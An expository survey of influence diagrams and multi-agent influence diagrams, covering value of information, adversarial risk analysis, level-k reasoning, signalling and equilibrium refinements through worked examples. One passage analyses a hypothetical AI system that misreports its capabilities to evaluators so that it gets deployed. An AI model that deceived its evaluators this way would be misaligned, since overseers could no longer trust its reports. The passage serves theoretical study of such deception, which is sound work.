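The university could withhold each applicant's high school from the model. To illustrate the effect, suppose there are two schools, and 80% of students from the first later earn high grades, compared with 40% from the second. There are two racial groups of equal size, and 90% of one group and 10% of the other attend the first school. The model predicts "high" or "low" grades for each applicant.

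| Inputs besides gender | Accuracy of the best model |
|---|---|
| High school | 70% |
| High school and race | 70% |
| None | 60% |
| Race | 66% |

With the high school as an input, the best model predicts "high" for the first school and "low" for the second. Adding race as an input doesn't improve the predictions, because the school already provides all the information that race could give about the grade. So race has no value of information here, although the model's predictions respond to it.

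Without the high school as an input, the best model predicts "high" for everyone, and accuracy falls by ten percentage points. No path now runs from race to the prediction, so the response incentive is gone. But race still influences schooling and grades, and knowing race would now raise accuracy by six points. If the university later added an input that race affects, such as a home address, the response incentive could return. Gender also remains among the inputs, so a badly trained model could still use it.

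Designers sometimes want a response incentive. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a shutdown button, which an AI system should have reason to obey. If the graph allows no response incentive on the button, some optimal policy ignores it.

### Several decisions

With more than one decision, the analyst has to repeat the test until no nonrequisite arcs are left, because removing one can make another nonrequisite. The order of removal does not affect the final graph. Nilsson and Lauritzen showed that the removed arcs have no value in a soluble diagram, where the best rule for each decision can be found without knowing the rules for earlier ones. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, later proved that, conversely, if an arc from a chance node survives, some choice of numbers makes the observation valuable.

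The coin example no longer proves this. Suppose an agent sees the coin before each of two decisions, and earns 1 if the second decision matches it. The agent can ignore the coin the first time and match it the second time, so the first observation has no value. Van Merwijk and colleagues solve this problem with a puzzle that makes the second decision depend on the first.

In their puzzle, the agent opens either a red or a blue box, each containing a random digit, 0 or 1. It then names a box and a digit. It earns 1 if the named box contains that digit, and another 1 if the named box's colour matches the coin, where heads means red. An agent that sees the coin before opening a box opens the matching one and earns 2. An agent that sees the coin only after opening a box has opened the wrong one half the time. It then does best to name the other box and guess the digit, which earns 1.5 on average.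 Overall it averages 1.75, so seeing the coin early is worth 0.25. For longer sequences of decisions, van Merwijk and colleagues add a puzzle for each later decision along the path.

Their result does not cover arcs from earlier decisions. Suppose a payoff depends directly on two decisions, and the agent observes nothing else. The test does not remove an arc from the first decision to the second, but the arc has no value, because the agent can fix the first action in advance and choose the second to suit it.

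An agent can benefit from remembering an earlier decision when that decision carries information. In *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) consider an agent that sees a coin at its first decision but not at its second, which has to match the coin. If the agent can see its first action when it makes the second decision, it can use that action to record how the coin landed and always earn 1. If it can't, it earns 0.5 on average.

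The graph they study is not soluble, and nobody has yet proved any test complete for such graphs. Lee and Bareinboim published a sound test in 2020 that requires several separation conditions. Carey, Lee and Evans prove that one of these conditions is necessary for a wide class of graphs, in the sense that observations can be valuable when it fails throughout the graph. Such proofs are difficult mainly because an earlier decision may pass the hidden answer to a later one, making the observation under test redundant. Their proof avoids this by hiding two random digits and letting the earlier decision pass on only one. Nobody yet knows whether the remaining conditions are necessary.

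### How large the value is

These tests show only whether a value can be positive. In the grade example, suppose 75% of the first group and 25% of the second attended the first school, instead of 90% and 10%. The graph would be the same, and race would still help to forecast grades. But half of the second group would earn high grades, so predicting "high" for everyone would be optimal, and race would be worth nothing to a model that didn't take the high school as an input. Everitt and colleagues accept that their method cannot compare the strength of different incentives and that it relies on the analyst drawing the right causal graph.

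In *What You Earn from What You Learn*, Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) study how much extra information can be worth when the payoffs are unknown. They take the probabilities and the timing of observations in a decision tree as given, and look for the largest factor by which extra information could multiply the best expected payoff, over all non-negative payoffs. For a buyer deciding whether to buy a used car that is equally likely to be good or bad, the factor is 2. With full information, the buyer can earn no more than the sum of what "always buy" and "never buy" would earn, which is at most twice the better of them.

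The same limit applies to any single choice between two actions if no payoff is negative. Seeing the oil multiplies the wildcatter's expected payoff by 55 ÷ 20 = 2.75, which exceeds the limit because drilling can lose money. If every outcome paid 70 more, no payoff would be negative and the factor would fall to 125 ÷ 90, or about 1.4, but the knowledge would still be worth 35. Adding a constant to every payoff therefore changes the factor but not the value of information.

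Berker and colleagues also prove that finding the factor for full information is NP-hard in general, even with no-forgetting. It is manageable when the agent confuses only a few situations at each decision. Under standard assumptions, finding the factor for restoring a forgetful agent's memory is even harder. An analyst still has to supply the payoffs and solve the diagram with and without the arc to get a figure like the wildcatter's 12.5.

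## How does one agent forecast what another will do?

The wildcatter is uncertain only about nature, but many decisions also depend on the choices of someone else, such as a rival bidder, a burglar or an opponent in a game. The simplest way to include that person is to draw their action as a chance node, like the patient's treatment in the health care provider's diagram. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2019) models a contest between Brenda and Charles by drawing his decision as a chance node in her diagram, which she can then solve like any other.

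### Three ways to draw the other agent's action

Suppose Bob and Alice play rock-paper-scissors. A win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and a tie scores 0. Bob believes from past rounds that Alice plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. His diagram has a decision node for his move, a chance node for hers and a utility node that depends on both. An arc joins the two moves only if one player sees the other's move before choosing.

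- If they move at the same time, no arc joins the moves. Paper earns Bob 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.25 a round. Rock earns 0 and scissors −0.25, so he plays paper.
- If Bob sees Alice's move first, an information arc runs from her move to his. He can win every round and earn 1.
- If Alice sees Bob's move first, an arc runs from his move to hers, and her probability table needs a separate entry for each of his moves. If she always picks the winning reply, he loses 1 whatever he does.

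An influence diagram can't contain arcs in both directions between the two players' moves, because they would form a cycle. Leaving out both arcs means only that neither move affects the other. The moves may still be related, since both players remember the earlier rounds.

Seeing an action does not reveal the reason for it. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine two mice competing for a piece of cheese that each can smell. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The information arc lets the first mouse observe the action, but to learn anything about the cheese from it, the mouse also needs a model of how the other decides.

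### An opponent who forecasts back

Alice may also be forecasting Bob. Suppose there is a probability q that she has worked out that paper is his best move, and so plays scissors. Otherwise she plays with her usual frequencies. Bob's expected earnings are then

paper: (1 − q) × 0.25 − q = 0.25 − 1.25q

rock: (1 − q) × 0 + q = q

Rock is better once q exceeds 1/9. Bob should therefore play Rock instead of the best reply to Alice's usual play, even if he thinks there is only a 12% chance that she has anticipated that reply.

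This calculation still has no arc from Bob's move to Alice's. She has predicted what his analysis would recommend, so if he plays rock instead, she still plays scissors and loses. If she could instead see his hand with probability q, the diagram would need the arc. She would answer rock with paper when she saw it, so rock would earn −q. Paper would still earn 0.25 − 1.25q, which makes it the better move for every q below 1. The best move for a given q therefore depends on whether Alice responds to Bob's reasoning or to his actual move.

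### Where the probabilities come from

One source of forecasts is the other agent's past behaviour, as with Alice's usual frequencies. This needs no theory of what that agent wants or knows. *A Graphical method for simplifying Bayesian Games* (Thwaites and Smith, 2017) reports that some researchers prefer this approach because most people do not maximise expected utility. But past records help little in a new situation, or if the other agent will respond to something that has never varied before.

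An analyst can also draw the other agent's own influence diagram, solve it first and use the solution as a forecast. This is the main idea of adversarial risk analysis, which David Ríos Insua and colleagues introduced in 2009 for problems such as counter-terrorism and cyber-security. The analyst advises only one side and rarely knows the opponent's utilities or beliefs, so she assigns probabilities to them. Her uncertainty about them makes her uncertain about his action.

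Suppose a warehouse owner is deciding whether to post a guard at the gate, where a burglar would see him. A break-in succeeds 80% of the time without a guard and 20% of the time with one. A successful break-in costs the owner 100. If it fails, the burglar loses 20. If it succeeds, he gains an amount V, and the owner considers every value from 0 to 100 equally likely. She solves his problem once for each of her options:

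- Without a guard, he breaks in if 0.8 × V exceeds 0.2 × 20, which means V is above 5. The probability of a break-in is 0.95.
- With a guard, he breaks in if 0.2 × V exceeds 0.8 × 20, which means V is above 80. The probability is 0.2.

These two probabilities fill the table for the burglar's action. The owner's expected loss is 0.95 × 0.8 × 100 = 76 without a guard and 0.2 × 0.2 × 100 = 4 with one, so a guard is worth up to 72. If she had relied on past break-ins at unguarded warehouses, she might have used 0.95 in both cases. She would then have left out the deterrence and valued the guard at only 57. If the guard were hidden and the burglar assumed there was none, 57 would be the right figure.

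Real problems have too many unknowns to solve by hand. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual method for simultaneous choices. A computer draws a possible set of utilities and beliefs for the attacker, finds his best attack, and repeats this many times. The share of draws in which an attack is best becomes its probability in the defender's diagram. If the attacker sees the defender's choice first, the analyst solves the attacker's problem separately for each choice the defender could make, as *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) explains.

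Banks and colleagues divide the analyst's uncertainty into three parts. The owner doesn't know whether a break-in would succeed (aleatory uncertainty) or how much the burglar would gain from it (epistemic uncertainty). She also doesn't know how he makes decisions, which they call concept uncertainty. The calculation above leaves out concept uncertainty by assuming he maximises his expected gain.

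### How many levels of reasoning?

The analyst can use *level-k thinking* to forecast an opponent who is also forecasting. A level-0 player does not consider what others will do. A level-1 player chooses the best response to a level-0 player, a level-2 player chooses the best response to a level-1 player, and so on.

Banks and colleagues illustrate this with two people, Daphne and Apollo, who submit sealed bids for a rare book. In a simplified version of their example, Daphne is a level-2 bidder. She thinks that Apollo expects a bid of x dollars to beat hers with probability (x/200)⁹. If the book is worth v to him, he maximises

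(v − x) × (x/200)⁹

which gives a bid of 0.9v. Daphne doesn't know v, but she thinks it is between $140 and $200 and most likely to be near $170. She therefore expects a bid between $126 and $180, most likely near $153. If her probabilities rise and fall in straight lines around that peak and the book is worth $175 to her, her best bid is about $156, which has a 61% chance of winning.

Each extra level requires more guesswork. For a level-1 analysis, Daphne has to judge Apollo's utilities, his probabilities for the outcomes and his forecast of her bid. For a level-2 analysis, she derives that forecast by also judging what he thinks her utilities, probabilities and forecast are. Banks and colleagues say that people rarely go beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess. This gives an analyst of human opponents some reason to stop at level 2.

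### Networks of influence diagrams

*Networks of Influence Diagrams* (Gal and Pfeffer, 2008) puts the different levels into one graphical model. Each node of the network is a complete influence diagram, called a block, which represents the situation as some agent might see it. Within a block, a chance node called a *Mod node* gives the probability that another agent is using each of the available blocks to make its decision.

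Their main example is a program for rock-paper-scissors. Both players have a predictor, an algorithm that uses past moves to forecast the next one. If it forecasts rock for Alice, the blocks give these moves:

| Block | Player | How the player chooses | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton | Alice | Follows the predicted pattern | Rock |
| B1 | Bob | Beats Automaton | Paper |
| A1 | Alice | Beats B1 | Scissors |
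| B2 | Bob | Beats A1 | Rock |
| A2 | Alice | Beats B2 | Paper |

At the top level, Bob assigns probabilities to Automaton, A1 and A2, then plays the best response. He doesn't need more blocks for Alice, because these three cover all her moves and she would play rock again in the next one. The earlier calculation uses a smaller version of this network, with probability 1 − q on Automaton and q on A1.

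Bob can learn these probabilities as he plays. Suppose he starts with q = 0.1, so paper is still his best move, and Alice plays scissors. She would certainly play scissors if she had anticipated him, but only a quarter of the time otherwise. By Bayes' rule, q rises to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25) = 0.31. That is well above 1/9, so he switches to rock after one round, provided she keeps expecting paper.

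Gal and Pfeffer tested their program against the top ten entrants from the first automated rock-paper-scissors competition. It played ten matches of 3,000 rounds against each, revising its estimates after every round, and won every match. It did best against programs that predicted its next move with certainty from past patterns and did not account for the possibility that it was modelling them. It also beat programs that tried to anticipate their opponents' reasoning, which Gal and Pfeffer take as evidence that it had identified how many levels ahead those programs were reasoning.

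However, the opponents did not play at full strength. Gal and Pfeffer limited them to the last 100 rounds of history, although their own program used only four. They also stopped the competition's winner, Iocaine Powder, from switching to random play when it was losing, because they wanted to find out whether their program could learn Iocaine Powder's reasoning. The experiment suggests that it could, but does not show that the program would have won the original competition.

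The blocks can also represent disagreements about the world. In one of Gal and Pfeffer's baseball examples, Bob's team is pitching, and Alice can tell a runner to steal a base. Bob is sure that the runner is slow, but he thinks there is an 80% chance that Alice believes the runner is fast. He uses two blocks with the same graph and different tables for the runner's speed. Given the payoffs in the example, Alice would order a steal only if she believed the runner was fast, so Bob forecasts a steal with probability 0.8. If he had assumed that she shared his opinion of the runner, he would have forecast no steal.

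An agent can also use a Mod node to forecast its own later mistakes. Gal and Pfeffer describe a toothpaste company whose executives know that buying an advertisement will make them too confident about sales, so they may increase production too much. When they decide whether to advertise, they can treat the production decision as one that their overconfident selves will make. If the overproduction would cost more than the advertisement earns, they are better off not advertising.

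### Forecasts that change over time

A Mod node works well for a single encounter, but in a longer one the other agent also learns. Interactive dynamic influence diagrams therefore track what the other agent might believe at each step. In *Graphical Models for Interactive POMDPs*, Doshi, Zeng and Chen build these diagrams from the partially observed decision processes described earlier, in which an agent acts repeatedly without seeing the true state.

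The new element is a *model node*, whose possible values are complete models of the other agent. A dashed arrow called a policy link connects it to a chance node for that agent's action. To fill in the chance node's probability table, the analyst solves every candidate model. If a model has one best action, the analyst gives that action probability 1. If several actions tie, the analyst splits the probability equally among them. The forecast is the average of these probabilities over the models, weighted by how likely each model is. The analyst can then replace the model node and the policy link with ordinary chance nodes and arcs, and solve the resulting diagram with standard software.

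A second new arrow, the model update link, joins the model nodes of successive periods. In each period, the other agent acts and observes something, so its beliefs change. Every candidate model therefore splits into several, one for each combination of a best action and an observation. The first agent cannot see which is correct, but it can work out how likely each is.

In one of Doshi and colleagues' examples, two agents face two doors, one of which hides a tiger. In each period, an agent can open a door or listen. The first agent identifies the direction of the tiger's growl correctly only 65% of the time, while the other agent does so 95% of the time. When the other agent opens a door, the first has a 95% chance of hearing it creak. The first agent may therefore learn more about the tiger from the other agent's behaviour than from the growls it hears itself, but only if it has a model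 of how the other agent's actions depend on what that agent hears.

The number of models can grow quickly, from M at the start to as many as M × (A × O)ᵀ⁻¹ by period T, where A is the number of actions and O the number of observations. With three actions and two observations, two models could become 12 in the second period and 2,592 in the fifth. Doshi and colleagues hold the number constant by grouping models with similar beliefs, which are likely to lead to the same actions, and keeping a few representatives. They prove a limit on the resulting error in the other agent's policy, and report that the method reduces computation on the tiger problem and a machine maintenance problem.

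The nesting of models also has to end at some level. A level-2 agent has models of a level-1 agent, which has models of a level-0 agent. A level-0 agent has no model of anyone else and treats other agents' actions as noise in the environment. The lowest model can also be a simple rule or a fixed set of probabilities. The analyst solves the lowest models first and works upwards.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005) argue that modelling other agents in this way gives solutions at least as good as treating them as part of the environment, and usually better, because it improves the predictions. That advantage depends on having a good model among the candidates. But Rajcic and Søgaard think the recursion makes it computationally intractable to account for mutual influence between agents, and that every practical method must approximate.

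### When agents disagree about the game itself

The other agent may be wrong about the situation. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) covers this case by extending multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs), which have decision and utility nodes for several agents. Each agent has its own diagram of the game, along with beliefs about the other agents' diagrams, about their beliefs about everyone else's diagrams, and so on. The diagrams can differ in their arcs as well as their numbers.

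In one hypothetical example, a human evaluates an AI system that has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities otherwise. The system reports its capabilities as high or low, and the human decides whether to deploy it. She can see its true capabilities and uses the report to test its honesty. The system's utility is 1 if she deploys it and −1 if she doesn't. Her utility is 1 if she deploys it after a true report, −5 if she deploys it after a false one, and 0 if she doesn't deploy it.

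The system misunderstands the test. It believes that she sees only the report, so its diagram is missing the information arc from its capabilities to her decision. It also believes that she wants to deploy it only if its capabilities are low.

Foxabbott and colleagues forecast what happens by working up from the deepest beliefs, using a method they call *recursive best response*:

1. The system imagines a human who expects truthful reports. She would deploy it whenever it reported low capabilities.
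2. The system's best response is to report low capabilities every time, and it expects her always to deploy it.
3. The real human knows what the system believes, so she predicts this behaviour. She compares the report with the true capabilities and deploys the system only if they match.

The system is therefore deployed in the 90% of cases where its capabilities really are low, and its average utility is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. It expected 1, which it would have achieved with this human by always telling the truth.

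Most earlier work assumes that all the agents start with the same probabilities and that each updates them on its own information. That is impossible here because the system is certain of its own diagram even when the human's is correct, so the shared starting probabilities would have to give the correct diagram a probability of zero. Foxabbott and colleagues say that networks of influence diagrams also rely on this assumption, although Gal and Pfeffer present the disagreement about the runner as a way of relaxing it.

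Foxabbott and colleagues prove that these models still have a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own, if the possibilities are finite and the agents forget nothing. But they consider it a poor forecast. The human's policy has to specify what she would do in the game that the system imagines. She is certain that this game is not the real one, so her choices in it don't affect her expected utility, and an equilibrium allows her to make them at random. The system believes that the imagined game is real and that she is rational, so it has no reason to expect her to act at random.

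Recursive best response avoids this problem, but its answer depends on the beliefs at the lowest level, which the analyst has to supply. It also requires each agent to assign some probability to a game in which its observations could occur. The paper is theoretical and does not test whether real AI systems reason this way.

### What if the other agent adapts?

One objection to all these methods is that a forecast may stop being true once someone acts on it. Alice's usual frequencies describe how she played against Bob's old policy. If he starts playing paper every round, she has a reason to switch to scissors. If she then plays scissors every round, he loses 1 a round instead of earning 0.25. Doshi and colleagues make the same point about diagrams that treat other agents as automatons whose action probabilities never change.

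Adding levels helps only if Bob picks the right one. If he reasons as far as block B2, he loses to an opponent using A2. Game theorists avoid this problem by looking for an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability 1/3. Bob then averages zero whatever Alice does, even if she knows his policy.

The main reply is that equilibrium requires more shared knowledge than agents usually have. In the standard version, each player knows the others' utilities and beliefs, and everyone knows that everyone knows them. Banks and colleagues consider this unrealistic when adversaries conceal their aims, and even in an auction, where two bidders may privately hold different views about what the book is worth to a third. There may also be several equilibria, and an agent then has no way to know which one the others will follow. An equilibrium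 policy also may not be the best one against an opponent who doesn't play the equilibrium. In the rock-paper-scissors competition, the programs that played the equilibrium finished in the middle of the rankings because they broke even against everyone. Banks and colleagues accept that none of these criticisms is decisive, and that game theorists have worked hard to answer them.

Thwaites and Smith think that critics overstate how much game theory requires. In their approach, the players need to share only the structure of the game, which includes who observes what and which variables each player's utility depends on, and can estimate the numbers for themselves. In one example, a government department tries to counter a website that radicalises vulnerable people. Each side can use the shared structure to work out which information a rational opponent would ignore, and leave it out of the forecast.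 This requires much less common knowledge, but the forecast's accuracy still depends on the estimates.

In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to a correct forecast never does worse than the equilibrium policy of playing at random, because Bob can always play at random himself and average zero. The case for equilibrium therefore depends on how wrong his forecast might be. Given Alice's usual frequencies, playing paper beats random play only if there is less than a 20% chance that she has anticipated it. Iocaine Powder did not need an advance estimate of how wrong its forecasts might be, because it acted on them while they were working and went back to the equilibrium policy when it started to lose.

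## What changes when every agent's action is a decision node?

In rock-paper-scissors, Bob's diagram had a chance node for Alice's move, and he needed a forecast to fill it in. A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) gives Alice her own decision node, and the analyst looks for policies that make sense for both players at once.

*Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) introduced these diagrams with a story about two neighbours, also called Alice and Bob. Alice is thinking of building a patio, but a tree in Bob's yard blocks her view of the ocean. She can poison the tree, which may make it sick. Bob can't tell whether she has poisoned it, but he can see whether it is sick. He can pay for a tree doctor, who makes the tree less likely to die over the winter. Alice then decides whether to build, knowing whether a doctor has come but not how healthy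 the tree is.

The diagram has three decision nodes. The poisoning and the patio belong to Alice, and the call to the doctor belongs to Bob. Each utility node also belongs to one of them, but the chance nodes, such as the tree's sickness, belong to neither. The arcs have their usual meanings. Once both neighbours have adopted a policy, the analyst can calculate each one's expected utility.

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. In symbols, for every agent i and every other policy πᵢ′ that it could adopt,

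EUᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ EUᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ)

where EUᵢ is the agent's expected utility and π₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's policies. With a single agent, this just means that the policy is the best available. The analyst no longer has to supply a forecast of the other agent, because in equilibrium each agent's policy is the best response to what the others actually do.

### Diagrams and game trees

Game theorists usually draw a game that unfolds over time as a tree, which has the same drawback as a decision tree. Koller and Milch illustrate this with a road being built from north to south through undeveloped land, with plots on both sides. When the road reaches a plot, the owner chooses what to build there. Her utility depends on what she builds, on how suitable her land is, which only she knows, and on what her neighbours build to the north, to the south and across the road. She can see only the two buildings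 just to the north, one on each side of the road.

Each decision has at most three information arcs, however long the road is, so the diagram grows in proportion to the number of plots. The tree must branch on every owner's land and every owner's choice. If land and choice each have three possible values, the tree for n plots has 3²ⁿ tips. With 34 plots, the tree has about 3 × 10³² tips, while the diagram's tables need fewer than 8,500 numbers.

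Koller and Milch accept that the tree can be exponentially smaller when the available choices differ from branch to branch, as in the reactor problem.

### What one information arc does

Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make. Firm 1 produces q₁ and firm 2 produces q₂, and the market price is 1 − q₁ − q₂. Each firm's profit is the price times its own output, so both decisions have arcs to both profits.

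First suppose that neither firm sees the other's output before choosing its own. Firm 1's profit is q₁ × (1 − q₁ − q₂), which is highest when q₁ = (1 − q₂)/2, so Firm 1 has to forecast q₂ to choose well. Firm 2 likewise has to forecast q₁, and its best output is q₂ = (1 − q₁)/2. Both equations hold only if each firm produces 1/3. The price is then 1/3 and each firm earns 1/9.

Now add an information arc from q₁ to q₂, so that firm 2 sees firm 1's output. Firm 2 no longer needs a forecast and simply produces (1 − q₁)/2. Firm 1 can work this out, so it expects a profit of

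q₁ × (1 − q₁ − (1 − q₁)/2) = q₁ × (1 − q₁)/2

which is highest when q₁ = 1/2. Firm 2 then produces 1/4.

| | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arc between the decisions | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| Firm 2 observes q₁ | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |

Economists call these the Cournot and Stackelberg models. Firm 1 gains in the Stackelberg model because its output now influences firm 2's. Firm 2 makes half a unit less for each extra unit firm 1 makes. If firm 2 could not see firm 1's output, producing 1/2 would be a mistake, because firm 2 would still produce 1/3 and firm 1 would earn only 1/12.

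Unlike a single agent, firm 2 is worse off for having the information. It could ignore what it sees, but firm 1 knows that it won't, because once firm 1 has produced 1/2, firm 2 earns 1/16 by cutting back to 1/4 and only 1/18 by sticking to 1/3. Firm 2 is hurt because firm 1 knows about the arc. If firm 2 had found out q₁ secretly, firm 1 would still have produced 1/3, and both would have earned 1/9.

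### What a degree signals

Firm 2 can see everything about its rival that affects its own profit. But an observer often sees an action without the reason for it, as with the mouse that walks away from the cheese. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) studies a standard example from the job market. A worker knows whether they are hard-working or lazy, and decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system sees whether the worker has a degree, but not the worker's temperament, and decides whether to offer a job.

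A job adds 5 to the worker's utility. Going to university subtracts 1 if the worker is hard-working and 2 if the worker is lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working one.

| Temperament | University? | Worker's utility if hired | Worker's utility if rejected | Firm's utility if it hires | Firm's utility if it rejects |
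|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-working | No | 5 | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| Hard-working | Yes | 4 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| Lazy | No | 5 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Lazy | Yes | 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

The degree does not affect the firm's utility, so it matters only as evidence of whether the applicant is hard-working. If the firm thinks an applicant is hard-working with probability b, hiring is worth 3b − 2(1 − b) = 5b − 2 and rejecting is worth −b. The firm should hire when b is above 1/3 and is indifferent when b equals 1/3.

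Suppose half of all workers are hard-working. Hammond and colleagues find three kinds of equilibrium, and none of them has only hard workers going to university and the firm hiring only graduates. If the firm hired that way, a lazy worker would get nothing without a degree and 5 − 2 = 3 with one, so lazy workers would go to university too.

**Nobody goes to university.** An applicant without a degree is hard-working with probability 1/2, so the firm hires them. Every worker gets 5, and a degree would only reduce that. The firm never meets a graduate, so how it would treat one doesn't affect the equilibrium.

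**Half of the hard workers and none of the lazy ones get a degree.** Every graduate is then hard-working, so the firm hires all of them. Hard workers without a degree make up a quarter of the population and lazy workers make up half, so b, the probability that a worker without a degree is hard-working, is 1/3. At that value the firm is indifferent between hiring and rejecting a worker without a degree, and it hires with probability 4/5. A hard worker then gets 5 − 1 = 4 with a degree and 4/5 × 5 = 4 without one, so is also indifferent. A lazy worker gets 4 without a degree and 3 with one, so prefers not to get one.

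**When everybody goes to university**, a degree reveals nothing about a worker. The firm hires graduates because half of them are hard-working. It hires workers without a degree with a probability of at most 3/5, so skipping university is worth at most 3, which is what a lazy worker gets by going. Hard workers get 4 and lazy ones get 3, for an average of 7/2.

The worker's expected utility is therefore 5, 4 or 7/2, depending on the equilibrium. The firm's is 1/2 in all three, so the degrees leave workers worse off without benefiting the firm. The last equilibrium depends on the firm being willing to turn away anyone without a degree, which makes sense only if it would believe that such an applicant is at least twice as likely to be lazy as hard-working. Everyone goes to university in this equilibrium, so no applicant ever tests that belief.

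An analyst cannot tell from the diagram which equilibrium to expect. An analyst who asks how well off the worker will be gets three answers and needs further evidence to choose between them. Observing a single graduate, for instance, would rule out the first.

### Whose rule does an agent need to know?

Firm 2 and the hiring system both see the other agent's action. Firm 2 doesn't need to know the rule by which firm 1 chose its output, because only the output affects its profit, but the hiring system needs to know the worker's rule. If half of the hard workers and none of the lazy ones go to university, a graduate is certain to be hard-working. If everybody goes, the chance is 1/2. If only lazy workers go, the system should reject every graduate.

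Koller and Milch call the rule at a decision D′ *strategically relevant* to another decision D if changing only that rule can make a rule that was best for D no longer best. In that case, they also say that D relies on D′.

An analyst can test for strategic relevance before choosing any numbers. She adds a decision-rule node as an extra parent of D′, like the ones MacDermott and colleagues use for Newcomb's problem, and checks whether

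rule at D′ ⊥ U_D | D and the observations at D

where U_D stands for the utility nodes that belong to D's agent and are downstream of D. If the two are d-separated, the agent can choose its rule for D without knowing the rule at D′. Koller and Milch prove that the test is sound and complete in the same sense as the test for useful observations.

The test gives these results in the examples so far:

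- **The observing firm.** The path is *rule for q₁* → q₁ → *firm 2's profit*. Firm 2 knows q₁, which blocks the path, so it doesn't need firm 1's rule. Without the information arc the path is open, and it does.
- **The hiring system.** The path is *rule for education* → *education* ← *temperament* → *firm's utility*. Education is a collider, so seeing the degree opens the path.
- **Bob and his tree.** The path is *rule for poisoning* → *poisoning* → *sick tree* → *dead tree* → *Bob's utility*. Bob never sees whether Alice poisoned the tree, but he sees whether it is sick, and that blocks the path.

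Relevance often runs in only one direction. Firm 1 needs to know firm 2's rule because it chooses before firm 2 has produced anything. In the job market, the worker also needs to know the firm's hiring rule, so each side's best rule depends on the other's.

Simultaneous moves don't always make rules relevant. If firm 2's output had no effect on the price firm 1 could charge, firm 1 could ignore firm 2's rule even without observing anything.

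### Solving a game in parts

A relevance graph has one node for each decision, and its arcs show which decisions rely on which. In the story of the tree, Bob's decision relies on neither of Alice's. Alice's patio decision relies on Bob's rule, because what she can infer about the tree from a doctor's visit depends on when Bob would call one. Her poisoning decision relies on both other decisions. So the analyst can find Bob's best rule first, then the rule for the patio, then the rule for the poisoning. This is ordinary backward reasoning, even though neither neighbour can see everything the other has done.

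In the job market, the two decisions rely on each other, so the analyst has to solve them together. Koller and Milch's general method puts two decisions in the same group if each relies on the other, either directly or through a chain of other decisions. The analyst starts with a group that relies on no decision outside it, converts that part of the diagram into a small game tree and finds an equilibrium. She then treats those decisions as chance nodes and moves on to the next group. Koller and Milch prove that the combined policies are a Nash equilibrium of the whole game if all the agents have perfect recall, the game theorists' term for no-forgetting.

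On the road, an owner's decision relies on the decisions of the owners across from her and immediately to the south. It doesn't rely on decisions to the north, because she can see what is already there. Each group is therefore a pair of plots facing each other, and the analyst solves the groups from south to north.

Koller and Milch tested the method on roads of different lengths, with three possible values for each variable. Even four plots are too many for the standard approach, which lists every combination of the players' deterministic policies. An owner with three observations faces 27 cases and has about 7.6 trillion possible rules, and the complete list has more than 10²⁷ entries. Koller and Milch solved a road with 34 plots in about an hour and 21 minutes by dividing the game into pairs. The solving time grew polynomially with the number of plots.

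The road example suits the method because no group ever contains more than two decisions. In a sealed-bid auction, each bidder's best bid can depend on every other bid, so all the decisions form one group and the method saves no computation. Koller and Milch left open whether an analyst could exploit the structure within a group. Their method also returns only one equilibrium, even if the game has several.

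### Threats that nobody would carry out

The two-firm calculation assumed that firm 2 would respond to q₁ in its own best interest, which Nash equilibrium alone doesn't require. Suppose firm 2 adopts the rule "produce 1/2 if firm 1 produces nothing, and otherwise produce enough to push the price down to zero". Firm 1 then earns nothing whatever it does, so it can do no better than produce nothing, and firm 2 earns 1/4. Neither firm can gain by changing its policy alone. But if firm 1 did produce 1/2, firm 2 would earn nothing by following its rule, when it could earn 1/16 by producing 1/4.

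Game theorists exclude such threats by requiring an equilibrium in every subgame, which is a part of the game that can be solved separately. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) extended this idea to MAIDs. In a MAID, a subgame is a part of the diagram that contains every variable whose rule or probability table is relevant to the decisions in it, and every variable on a directed path between two of its members. Each subgame also fixes the values of the variables outside it. A *subgame perfect equilibrium* is a set of policies that is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame that the players could reach.

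For the two firms, each value of q₁ leaves a subgame in which only firm 2 has a decision. Firm 2 must therefore produce (1 − q₁)/2 for every q₁, and firm 1's best reply is to produce 1/2. This excludes the rule "produce 1/3 whatever firm 1 does", which would have been part of a Nash equilibrium in which each firm earns 1/9.

The 2021 paper has a similar example. Two competing taxis choose between an expensive hotel and a cheap one, and the second sees where the first has stopped. In one Nash equilibrium, the second always stops at the expensive hotel, so the first goes to the cheap one. But if the first taxi were already at the expensive hotel, the second would earn 2 by joining it and 3 by going to the cheap one. Only one of the game's three deterministic equilibria is subgame perfect.

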